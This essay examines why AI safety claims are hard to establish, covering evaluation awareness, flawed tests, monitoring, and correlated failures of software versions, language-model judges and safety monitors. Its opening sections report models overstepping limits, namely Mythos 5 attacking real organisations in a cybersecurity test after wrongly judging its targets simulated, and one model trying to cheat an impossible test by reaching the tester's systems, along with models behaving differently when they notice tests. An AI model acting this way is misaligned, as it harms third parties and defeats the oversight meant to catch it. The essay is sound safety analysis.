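Testers can therefore disagree about what a good result means. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests of this kind. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the difference. After seeing early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research doubted that it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial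 further experiments, according to the LessWrong post *where we are on evaluation awareness*.

Bad results are easier to interpret. A model that does something dangerous in a test is clearly capable of it, although the test may not show how often it would do so in use. The model may also have misbehaved only because it thought nothing was real. AISI had to consider this possibility after a cybersecurity test in which it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

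Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to count such behaviour as important evidence of a failure of alignment even if the model mentions a simulation. That seems right, and it means that the tests can still reveal a danger but that a clean result is weaker evidence of safety.

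### Tests that are not what they seem

Testers can also be wrong about their own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given the models access to it. Anyone who relied on the testers' description would have misread the results.

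The search for such errors was itself incomplete at first. Anthropic initially scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth, dating from January, in a set of transcripts that the first scan had missed and that also turned out to involve internet access. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The wider search is reassuring, but the first would also have seemed reassuring to anyone who did not know about the missing transcripts.

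Some test errors make a model look less capable than it is. UK AISI once ran a cybersecurity test that a configuration mistake had made impossible. The model went so far in trying to cheat that it wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test systems. A tester who saw only the failing score might have concluded that the model lacked the skill.

The model may even have helped to build the test. *Evaluation Awareness*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, reports that developers used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to debug the systems that evaluated them. Such a test is not a fully independent check, because its result depends partly on the model being checked.

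UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that testers had allowed internet access so that models would have the same tools as a real attacker. After the Mythos 5 incident, the institute restricted that access. This makes accidents less likely but may also make the tests less like real attacks.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may notice tests more often than the company believes. The company says it is "very unlikely" that its checks have missed severe and pervasive misalignment. If that meant a 1% chance, this doubt alone would be 100,000 times larger than a claimed risk of one in ten million.

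### Replies, and harms that cannot be undone

A developer who accepts all this might still release a system in stages, so that early use serves as a realistic test. But by the formula for an assessor with no other information, a system that has run for 10,000 hours without a failure has only a 1% chance of reaching a million. That chance is the same whether the developer expands use in one step or in a hundred. Expanding slowly limits how many people the first failure affects and gives the developer time to repair the fault, so it works well for failures that are small at first.

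Gradual release offers much less protection if the first failure is a catastrophe. Years without a catastrophe are also weak evidence of safety, because ruling out a yearly chance of 10% with 99% confidence takes 44 of them. If the first users are a few trusted companies, developers learn little from their experience about what attackers will do later. Developers can learn from near misses, but only if near misses usually come before catastrophes and developers notice them.

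Another reply is to claim less. Experts could not agree that the software in the main protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, would fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Bishop and colleagues recount how a review found that a limit of one failure in 1,000 demands would be enough, partly because engineers could make a stronger claim for a simpler backup system. Regulators licensed the reactor on that basis, and later tests supported the one-in-1,000 claim with high confidence. A modest claim can therefore be acceptable even where an accident could do permanent harm, provided that something else reduces the risk.

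A modest claim can also be enough if the alternative is worse. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a moderately dependable surgical robot, which might reduce the risk to patients because human surgeons also make mistakes. A patient's death is irreversible, but hospitals can compare death rates and stop using the robot if more patients die. An AI developer facing a catastrophe that could happen only once has no death rates to compare. If it claimed that the yearly chance of catastrophe was one in 1,000 instead of one in ten million, the chance over 50 years would be about 5%. Stating this would be more honest than claiming a safety level that nobody can demonstrate, but people would still have to decide whether to accept the risk.

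The remaining reply is to monitor the system in use and step in when something goes wrong. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes how monitoring can detect worrying behaviour and trigger automatic safeguards or human review, but adds that the effectiveness and limits of many techniques are poorly understood. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found from AISI's pre-release tests that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

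Irreversible harm has to be blocked before it happens. A monitor that reads transcripts an hour later can help staff cancel a stolen password, but it can't help them recall a released pathogen. Anthropic's risk report treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, and distinguishes monitoring after the fact from measures that block an action. To reduce the chance of an irreversible act from one in a thousand to one in ten million, a blocking monitor could miss no more than one attempt in 10,000. Showing this with 99% confidence would take about 46,000 realistic attempts by a model that did not behave differently because it was being tested, and the monitor would have to catch them all.

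## The case for combining several different checks

People who favour combining checks accept that no single test, proof or monitor can establish very high safety, but argue that several together might. Testers need about 46,000 tests without a miss to show with 99% confidence that a monitor misses no more than one dangerous attempt in 10,000, but only 44 to show that it misses no more than one in ten. If four monitors that each met the weaker limit failed independently, together they would let through no more than one attempt in 10,000, so 176 tests could establish the same limit as 46,000. The testers could be at least 96% confident that all four results were right, because the four 1% chances of error add up to at most 4%.

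Combining several safety techniques is called defence in depth, and OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares a single technique that fails with probability 0.01 with ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the ten fail independently, the probability that they all fail together is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. But if they all fail in exactly the same circumstances, the risk is one in ten, the same as using only one of them.

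The argument also assumes that any one working technique is enough to prevent the harm. But each check can also block safe actions. If ten checks each wrongly block 5% of safe actions, independently of one another, together they block about 40%. A developer might therefore require two checks to agree before blocking an action. That would make a miss 91 times as likely, although it would still be rare if the checks failed independently.

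### The formula for two checks

Suppose that one check misses a randomly chosen danger with probability p₁ and another misses it with probability p₂. If ρ is the correlation of their failures, then

joint failure = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two checks each miss one danger in ten, and their misses have a correlation of 0.4, the probability that both miss the same danger is 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09, or 0.046. The first term is the probability if the checks were independent, and the second is the correction for shared failures. When one check misses a danger, the other also misses it 46% of the time. Adding the second check therefore cuts the risk of missing a danger by about half, whereas adding an independent check would cut it to a tenth.

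Correlation does more damage when the checks are good. If each check misses one danger in 1,000 and the correlation between their misses is only 0.1, about one danger in 10,000 gets past both. If their misses were independent, it would be one in a million. Adding an equally good second check can't reduce the risk by a factor of more than 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so a correlation of 0.1 limits the improvement to tenfold however good the checks are.

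Adding a less reliable check can therefore be better if it fails in different circumstances from the existing one. If a developer's current check misses 10% of dangers, adding another that also misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.4 between their failures, leaves a 4.6% chance that both miss a danger. Adding an independent check that misses 20% would leave a 2% chance. Dung and Mai conclude that AI safety researchers should often prioritise techniques whose failures have little correlation with those of existing ones, even if the new techniques fail more often.

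The correlation between two checks' misses can be misleading when one check is much better than the other. If one misses 10% of dangers and the other misses 1%, the correlation can't exceed about 0.3. That sounds moderate, but at that value the worse check misses every danger the better one misses, so it adds nothing to the better one.

### Cases that are hard for everyone

It might seem that people who work separately will make independent mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this is usually wrong. They considered several versions of a program, written separately to the same specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose version would fail on it. Two programmers chosen at random will then both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs,

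joint failure = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input that matters is equally hard. Otherwise the versions fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the programmers never spoke to one another. Eckhardt and Lee thought equal difficulty was unlikely in most applications.

The same reasoning works for checks. Suppose that half of all dangers are easy, and a check misses each with probability 0.001, while the other half are hard, and a check misses each with probability 0.199. On average, a check misses one danger in ten. Two such checks both miss a danger with probability

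½ × 0.001² + ½ × 0.199² ≈ 0.02,

which is twice what independence predicts. If the first check misses a danger, it is 99.5% certain that the danger was a hard one, so the second check has about a 20% chance of missing it too.

Eckhardt and Lee invented an example in which the versions decide by majority vote. Almost 99% of inputs cause no failures in any version, and even the hardest inputs cause only a tenth of versions to fail. On average, a version fails on 2 of every 10,000 inputs. Five versions would be enough to bring the system below one failure in a billion if they failed independently, but because some inputs are harder than others, it takes 17.

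They also doubted that a single correlation could capture how several versions fail together, and the example of easy and hard dangers shows why. Ten checks of that kind would all miss the same danger about once in 20 million. Suppose instead that all ten checks always miss the same 1.2% of dangers, and that each independently has an 8.9% chance of missing any other danger. Each check still misses one danger in ten, and each pair still misses about one in 50, but all ten now miss about one in 84. Testers who measured only single checks and pairs couldn't tell these two situations apart, although dangers get past all ten checks more than 200,000 times as often in the second. So anyone who relies on many checks needs to know whether some dangers get past all of them.

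Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied this mathematics to methods of finding faults in a single program. They proved that running the same method twice generally finds fewer faults than it would if the runs were independent, because the first run tends to find the easy ones. Most engineers would probably expect this, and it is a good reason to switch methods after a while.

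### Methods with opposite weaknesses

Two checks that use different methods need not find the same cases hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to allow for this by giving each method its own difficulty for each case. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance:

joint failure = p₁p₂ + covariance of the two difficulties.

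Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose the first method misses half of the dangers with probability 0.001 each and the other half with probability 0.199 each, and the second method has these probabilities reversed. Each method still misses one danger in ten on average, but the chance that both miss any given danger is 0.001 × 0.199, or about 0.0002. Two independent checks with the same average miss rate would both miss a danger about 50 times as often, and two checks with the same weaknesses would do so about 100 times as often.

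Opposite weaknesses also help against an attacker who knows which cases are hard. If both checks struggle with the same half of the cases, the attacker can choose from that half and get past both about 4% of the time. If they struggle with different halves, the attacker gains nothing by choosing, because both checks fail together 0.02% of the time in either half.

Proof and testing seem to come close to this, because in the attack on lean-zip, testing found bugs only in code that the proofs did not cover. Littlewood and colleagues considered negative covariance unlikely for separately written programs. They found real benefits more plausible for fault-finding methods, because engineers can aim different methods at different kinds of fault. They add that engineers should weight each fault by how often it causes a failure, because two methods could together find many faults and still miss the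 few that cause failures most often.

Improving the checks can make them more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off in software, where debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may reduce the differences between versions.

Keeping teams apart can make it harder to catch mistakes in the requirements. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) compares the choices of two aircraft makers. Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 families, although their certification did not depend on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because using it would have meant restricting communication between software engineers and system engineers, who catch such mistakes by talking to each other. At the time of the review, nobody had reported a catastrophic failure due to software design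 faults in a system with diverse software. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much diversity contributed, since a single well-made version might have done as well.

### A simple check that may be perfect

An assessor needs to know the covariance to use Littlewood and Miller's formula, but hardly anyone knows it. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood consider estimating the dependence between two versions essentially as hard as assessing the whole system directly.

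Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way round this for one kind of pair. Channel A is complex, so engineers test it and estimate its probability of failure on demand, p. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never have a critical failure, however long it runs. The engineers estimate the probability q that it is not perfect. Either channel can make the system safe. The argument then has four steps:

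1. If B is perfect, the system never fails, because B acts even when A does not.
2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails every time A fails.
3. The system therefore fails only if A fails on this demand and B is imperfect.
4. B is either perfect or not, and this doesn't change from one demand to the next. To someone who already knows p, it gives no information about whether A will fail this time. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

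So the system fails on a random demand with probability at most p × q. If A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the limit is one in 100,000.

Hard demands don't undermine this multiplication, because the second step already assumes that an imperfect B fails on every demand where A fails. With two ordinary channels, the same multiplication would be a mistake, because a hard demand could make both fail. The assessor therefore needs only two numbers and doesn't have to estimate a covariance. However, the result may be much too pessimistic, since a B with one obscure fault would still catch most of A's failures.

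The idea came from work on the Sizewell B reactor. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, which nobody could plausibly claim to be free of faults. The backup is hard-wired, uses no software and does much less, so someone could at least conceivably claim that it is perfect. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that engineers could justify values of q between one in 100 and one in 10,000 for a simple channel with extensive proofs. They acknowledge that nobody had experience in assessing such probabilities.

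Engineers may find it hard to justify claiming even a small chance that a channel is perfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, therefore consider a channel that is only "quasi-perfect". For example, if channel B might fail once in a million demands instead of never, the limit rises by at most one in a million.

A language model that monitors another model is far too complex to be called perfect. A computer with no network connection is a better candidate for channel B, because whether it can reach the internet doesn't depend on how clever the model's plan is. But the chance that this isolation is imperfect still needs an honest estimate, as the configuration error in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests showed.

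### Where shared doubts come back

In practice, assessors don't know p and q and have to estimate them, and a single mistake can spoil both estimates. If channel A fails a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the assessors should worry that B's developers misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a third number, C, for the probability that some fault affects both channels. If there is such a fault, they assume that the system always fails. The limit becomes

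C + (1 − C) × p × q.

With C at one in 100,000, p at one in 1,000 and q at one in 100, the limit is about two in 100,000. If the engineers then improve both p and q to one in 10,000, pq falls a thousandfold, to one in 100 million, but the limit only halves, because C alone is one in 100,000. Further work on either channel would barely lower the limit unless it also reduced the shared doubt.

British assessors often refuse to accept any claim stronger than one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini called it absurd to apply one such limit to every system. Littlewood and Rushby later interpreted the limit more favourably, as an allowance for doubts that never fully go away, such as whether the safety requirements are right.

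Littlewood and Povyakalo's rule, "multiply the claims and add the doubts", works even if the assessor's doubts are dependent. An assessor who is 95% confident that p is below one in 10,000, and 90% confident that q is, can be at least 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. The remaining 15% doubt means that the worst-case failure probability is still about 0.15.

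In 2005, a connection between two checks defeated both on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London. Two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel, and the crew had to make an emergency landing in Amsterdam. Two computers managed the fuel, and the aircraft used whichever one seemed healthier. The chosen computer generated the right commands, but a fault prevented it from sending them. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system used its signal only if both computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. Both the fuel transfer and the warning failed because a computer that could not send commands still counted as working.

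False alarms can be dangerous. In 1997 an Airbus A300 was stalling and rolling violently when a monitor classified the extreme sensor readings as an equipment fault. It triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the pilots' main displays for a while as they tried to recover. The monitor was doing what its designers had specified, so even a perfect implementation of that specification would have triggered the reset. Littlewood and Rushby recommend that monitors check properties taken directly from the safety case, such as how fuel is distributed between the tanks, because the detailed requirements may be wrong.

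Burns and Littlewood think the doubts can be separated more cleanly in some narrow problems. In their example, two flight-control channels have to finish each calculation before a deadline. Engineers measure how long the first channel takes and use mathematical analysis to show that the second, which runs only the critical calculations, can never be late. Errors in the measurements seem to have little to do with errors in the analysis. But if the deadline itself is too long for stable flight, both channels can meet it and the aircraft can still crash. Burns and Littlewood exclude this case by assuming that the deadlines are correct, so someone else must assess whether they are.

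### Two lines of argument

A safety claim can also be supported by more than one kind of argument. Bloomfield and Littlewood's *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* examined whether two different arguments could justify more confidence in a claim than one. A British defence standard had suggested basing one argument on proof and the other on statistical testing.

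In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) modelled that combination mathematically. The safety claim in their model is that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. In the first argument for it, the system passes 4,602 tests without a failure, but the test oracle may be wrong. In the second, engineers verify the program against its specification, which may also be wrong. Littlewood and Wright pessimistically assume that a system always passes the tests if the oracle is wrong and always passes verification if the specification is wrong.

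The benefit of the second line varied greatly with the assessor's initial beliefs. In one example, each line alone left a doubt of 12% about the claim. Both together left 4.5%, a large improvement, although multiplying the two doubts would have suggested 1.4%. In another example, verification alone left a doubt of 12%, testing alone left 7.4%, and both together left 6.2%. Someone who had already run the tests would have gained little from adding verification.

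Much of the difference comes from how likely the specification and the oracle are to be wrong together. In the disappointing example, the assessor initially gave each a 20% chance of being wrong and a 10% chance that both were, compared with 4% if they were independent. In the successful example, the chances were 35% for the specification, 50% for the oracle and 10% for both, compared with 17.5% if they were independent. (The paper describes this association as positive, but its figures make it negative.) With independence, the same formula would have given a combined doubt of about 7% instead of 4.5%. So even the successful example depended on the assessor's belief that the two mistakes tended not to occur together, which seems optimistic if the same people wrote the specification and the oracle.

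A simpler calculation by Littlewood and Wright shows how much can depend on whether the oracle is also wrong when the specification is wrong. They assume that verification never makes a mistake when the specification is right, and that the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, the final doubt about the claim is 0.022%. If the oracle is always wrong in those cases, the doubt is 9.8%, about 450 times as much.

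An AI developer could face the same problem with a safety case based on a list of dangerous capabilities. Internal tests and an expert review might both find that the model has none of them. But if the list leaves out a capability that matters, neither check will find it, and their agreement is no evidence that the list is complete.

Littlewood and Wright even found that a second favourable result can reduce confidence. In their example, an assessor starts out 80% confident in the claim. A successful verification alone would raise this to 96.6%, and 10,006 clean tests alone would raise it to 99.96%. With both, the assessor is only 96.7% confident. The assessor expected fewer than one program in 100 to pass verification if the specification was correct, but any program to pass if it was wrong, so passing raises the chance that the specification is wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%. If the specification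 is wrong, the oracle probably is too, so the clean tests lose much of their value. Protective systems can't behave like this, because adding a second system that can also shut down a reactor never makes a missed shutdown more likely. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that some of the beliefs in the example look unrealistic, and they leave open whether real experts assessing real systems would hold beliefs that lead to the same result.

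## Measurements of how often separate checks fail together

How much a second check adds depends on how often it fails together with the first, which has to be measured. Researchers have done this for programs written separately to the same specification and for language models that answer or grade the same questions. In nearly all of this work, failures coincided much more often than they would if the checks were independent. The cause is harder to establish, but it determines whether using a different team, company or method would help.

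### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

The best-known test is from 1986. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by Knight and Leveson, examined N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a vote among the versions decides each output. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed faults that several programs shared.

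Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs. They compared 241 outputs from each run with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests, and counted any difference as a failure.

Six versions never failed, and the average failure probability was about 0.0007. But at least two versions failed on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed on two inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives about 127 as the number of inputs with at least two failures expected if the versions failed independently. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independent failures.

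In their published counts, when one version failed, another version picked at random failed on the same input about 1.8% of the time. If failures had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.05%. If the versions are treated as interchangeable, the correlation between their failures was only about 0.02, yet it accounts for nearly all the joint failures.

About half of the 45 faults occurred in two or more programs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which can fail in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others, when testing whether three points lie on a line, covered only one of the two angles at which this happens, 0 and 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of the problem might be harder than others, and when they asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the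 answers were surprisingly similar. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

Another explanation they offered is that compilers and tests may catch the mistakes that only one programmer makes but miss the misconceptions that many programmers share. The faults that remain after testing would then overlap more than the faults programmers originally made.

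### The argument about the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a founder of N-version programming, and three of his former students attacked these results for years. They argued that more disciplined development would have removed most of the faults. In their own study, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed from six programs before acceptance. They also objected that 200 tests were too few, that the programmers were students doing a class project, and that a six-page specification left little room for different designs.

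Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that researchers should count failures on the same input rather than identical faults, because a vote compares outputs. Many of the joint failures in their experiment came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the programs. A shared fault could also cause few joint failures. The mistake about cosines caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program that had it, but made more than one version fail on the same input only eight times. The UCLA team had published no failure rates for its six programs, so nobody could tell whether the programs failed independently.

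The 200 tests were only a condition of entry, and the students had already tested their own work. The specification was short because it stated what the program should do without saying how. The 64-page UCLA specification prescribed algorithms, which probably made the programs written from it more alike. One participant had more than ten years of professional scientific programming experience, but his or her program failed in some of the same cases as that of a student with no such experience.

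The most convincing evidence in the reply is a repeat of the experiment. A NASA-led project produced 20 programs at four universities by a method close to UCLA's, and a group that included one of the critics analysed them. The analysis also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. However, nobody had tried the experiment with professional programmers, and Knight and Leveson conceded that using them might change the result in either direction.

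They had never claimed that N-version programming was useless. In their data, voting among three versions cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004, or to about a seventeenth. But if the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that the voted systems would have failed at a rate of only about 0.000001. The voted systems actually failed more than thirty times as often as that.

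### The same problem for AI programmers

For *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the 1986 specification to AI systems that write software. Five such systems, running 23 models between them, each wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, making 69 attempts in total. Of these, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests and were then run on the million inputs, where 27 never failed. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

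Most of the overlap came from one geometry mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Using a different programming language did not prevent the mistake. In 81 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

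Voting in threes reduced the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131. About 68% of the possible trios never failed. Voting did almost nothing for the rest, which failed about 416 times on average and never more than 419 times, so in nearly all of them at least two members must have failed on the same few hundred inputs. The experiment used one small problem and one program per combination of system, model and language, so the exact numbers would probably change if someone ran it again.

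### Where independence cannot be tested

All these experiments used programs that failed often enough for joint failures to be observed. Butler and Finelli point out that such experiments can disprove independence but can never confirm it for the systems that need it most, because even a century of testing could miss the joint failures that matter.

A better formula can't easily avoid this problem. A system that takes a majority vote of three versions fails whenever two of them fail together, so it fails at least as often as any one pair does. A claim that the system fails less than once in a billion hours therefore implies the same claim for every pair, and measuring a pair to that standard takes as long as measuring the whole system. Evidence about independence comes from fairly unreliable programs, so applying it to very reliable ones is extrapolation.

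### Models that give the same wrong answer

AI developers increasingly use one language model to check another, so it matters whether models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on three sets of data: 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, 349 models' answers to another 12,032, and 20 models' ratings of how well 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions matched.

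When two of the 71 models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. For the 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

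Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same underlying architecture, but accuracy mattered more. Among the 71 models, sharing a company added about two percentage points to agreement, while agreement was about 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. More accurate models were therefore more alike in the mistakes they still made, even when the models came from different companies.

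The comparison with random choice probably exaggerates the problem, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If a question has three wrong answers, and 80% of mistakes fall on one of them and the rest split evenly, two models that err independently will agree 66% of the time when both are wrong. The measure also covers only questions that both models got wrong, and doesn't show how often that happens. A safety monitor that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" has just one possible wrong answer to each question, so two monitors that are both wrong always agree, and the measure needed is how often both are wrong.

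Shared mistakes do have a clear effect when one model grades another. If the grader marks an answer as correct whenever it matches its own, then

judged accuracy − true accuracy = P(both give the same wrong answer) − P(model right, grader wrong).

Suppose a model is right on 60% of questions and its grader on 80%. Both are wrong on 15% of questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those. The grader then wrongly accepts 9% of the model's answers and wrongly rejects 5%, so the model appears 64% accurate. Kim and colleagues found that graders overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones.

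*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect when models grade free-form answers. Nine models graded the answers of 39 others without an answer key. One grader, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51%. Across all nine graders, models whose mistakes resembled the grader's got higher marks, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Choosing a grader from another company therefore doesn't remove the bias if the two models make similar mistakes.

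### Nine judges worth about two

A developer might hope that a panel of models would cancel out such biases. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on language inference, which means deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli used three data sets of 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people, and treated the most common label for each item as correct.

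To express the overlap as a number of votes, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics. If k votes have errors of equal variance and an average correlation r, the average of the votes has (1 + (k − 1)r)/k times the variance of one vote. An average of n independent votes would have 1/n times that variance. Setting these equal gives

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

On the main data set the average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth

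9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes.

More judges of the same kind would hardly help. Five judges gave a result of 1.96, and as k grows, the result approaches only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas equally accurate independent judges would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. This count matters most if any single judge can block an action, because a danger then gets through only when every judge misses it. Between two and three independent judges, each with the nine judges' average error rate of 32%, would all have been wrong together about as often as these nine were.

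Kohli repeated the analysis on a fourth data set, RewardBench, in which judges choose the better of two responses. The last column of the table gives the accuracy that Kohli's simulation predicts for independent judges with the same error rates.

| Data set | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
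| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge matched or beat the panel every time. This comparison is somewhat unfair because nobody can know which judge is best without the correct answers. On the main data set, the panel was more accurate than the average judge (72.0% against about 67.5%), so a panel can make sense for a tester who can't tell which model to trust.

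More sophisticated ways of counting the votes helped little. Kohli tried giving more weight to accurate judges and using a standard method that estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes alone. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and the prediction for independent judges. Weights based on the correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation slightly, to 0.456.

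None of these measurements involved safety review. The judges were wrong on about a third of the main items, and some of those items have no clearly correct answer because the people who labelled them disagreed. Monitors that look for a model stealing a password may miss the same cases more or less often than these judges made the same errors. The judges were models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. Kohli notes that future models may be less correlated, but Goel and colleagues found that, up to early 2025, models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved.

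A larger panel gave much the same result. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) reports between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes from 32 models on the same three inference tasks. The number depends heavily on its definition. Measured by how many people's labels would vary in as many different ways as the models' answers, the same panels were worth between 4.2 and 6.5 people. By that measure, a different panel that judged 1,000 online comments for toxicity, a task closer to safety review, was worth only 2.8 people.

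### Hard cases or shared training

Eckhardt and Lee's model shows that checks with nothing in common still fail together if some cases are harder than others. Language models may instead fail together because companies train them on much of the same text by similar methods, which gives them the same misconceptions. A developer can measure how often two existing monitors both miss a danger without knowing which explanation is right, but the explanation matters when deciding what to change. If the cases are hard for every model, buying a monitor from another company will achieve little, but if similar training causes the failures, a differently trained model might catch what the first one missed.

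Kohli tried to separate the two explanations by sorting items by how much the hundred people had disagreed about them. Difficulty measured this way explained only 6.8% of the gap on the main data set, or 13.5% with a finer sorting, and at most about a third on any data set. That seems to favour shared training, but items that are hard for people may be easy for language models, and vice versa.

Suppose the chance of a mistake varies from item to item, following a beta distribution with the average error rate and correlation that Kohli measured, and the judges have nothing else in common. All nine should then be wrong on about 47 items in 1,000 and right on about 288. Kohli counted 51 and 290. Differences in difficulty are therefore enough to reproduce the pattern, as long as "difficulty" means difficulty for these particular models. The counts would look the same whether the models found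 those items hard because of the items themselves or because they all learned from the same text.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) make this argument more generally in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues. They took models and questions from the same two leaderboards and fitted a standard statistical model from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. The language models' errors were strongly correlated when difficulty was left out, but including it removed most of the correlation and made it slightly negative for some pairs of language models.

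They also prove that an analyst can always make the correlation disappear by defining difficulty in enough detail. In the extreme case, a question's difficulty could be defined as the list of models that will get it wrong. Controlling for that list would remove the correlation without explaining why the models fail on the same questions.

Analysts estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own mistakes, so their analysis is least able to detect the effects of shared training when all the models share it. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation between them seemed to vanish, because any question they all got wrong counted as hard. The correlation reappeared when the researchers added models from other companies, some of which had answered those questions correctly.

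*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) has an even clearer example. Fifteen small models made rough numerical estimates, and their errors tended to go in the same direction on the same questions, with correlations between models of 0.41 to 0.83 across four data sets. But when a single model was run repeatedly and the average error on each question was subtracted, the remaining errors had correlations of almost exactly zero. That measure would count thirty answers from one model to the same question as thirty independent checks.

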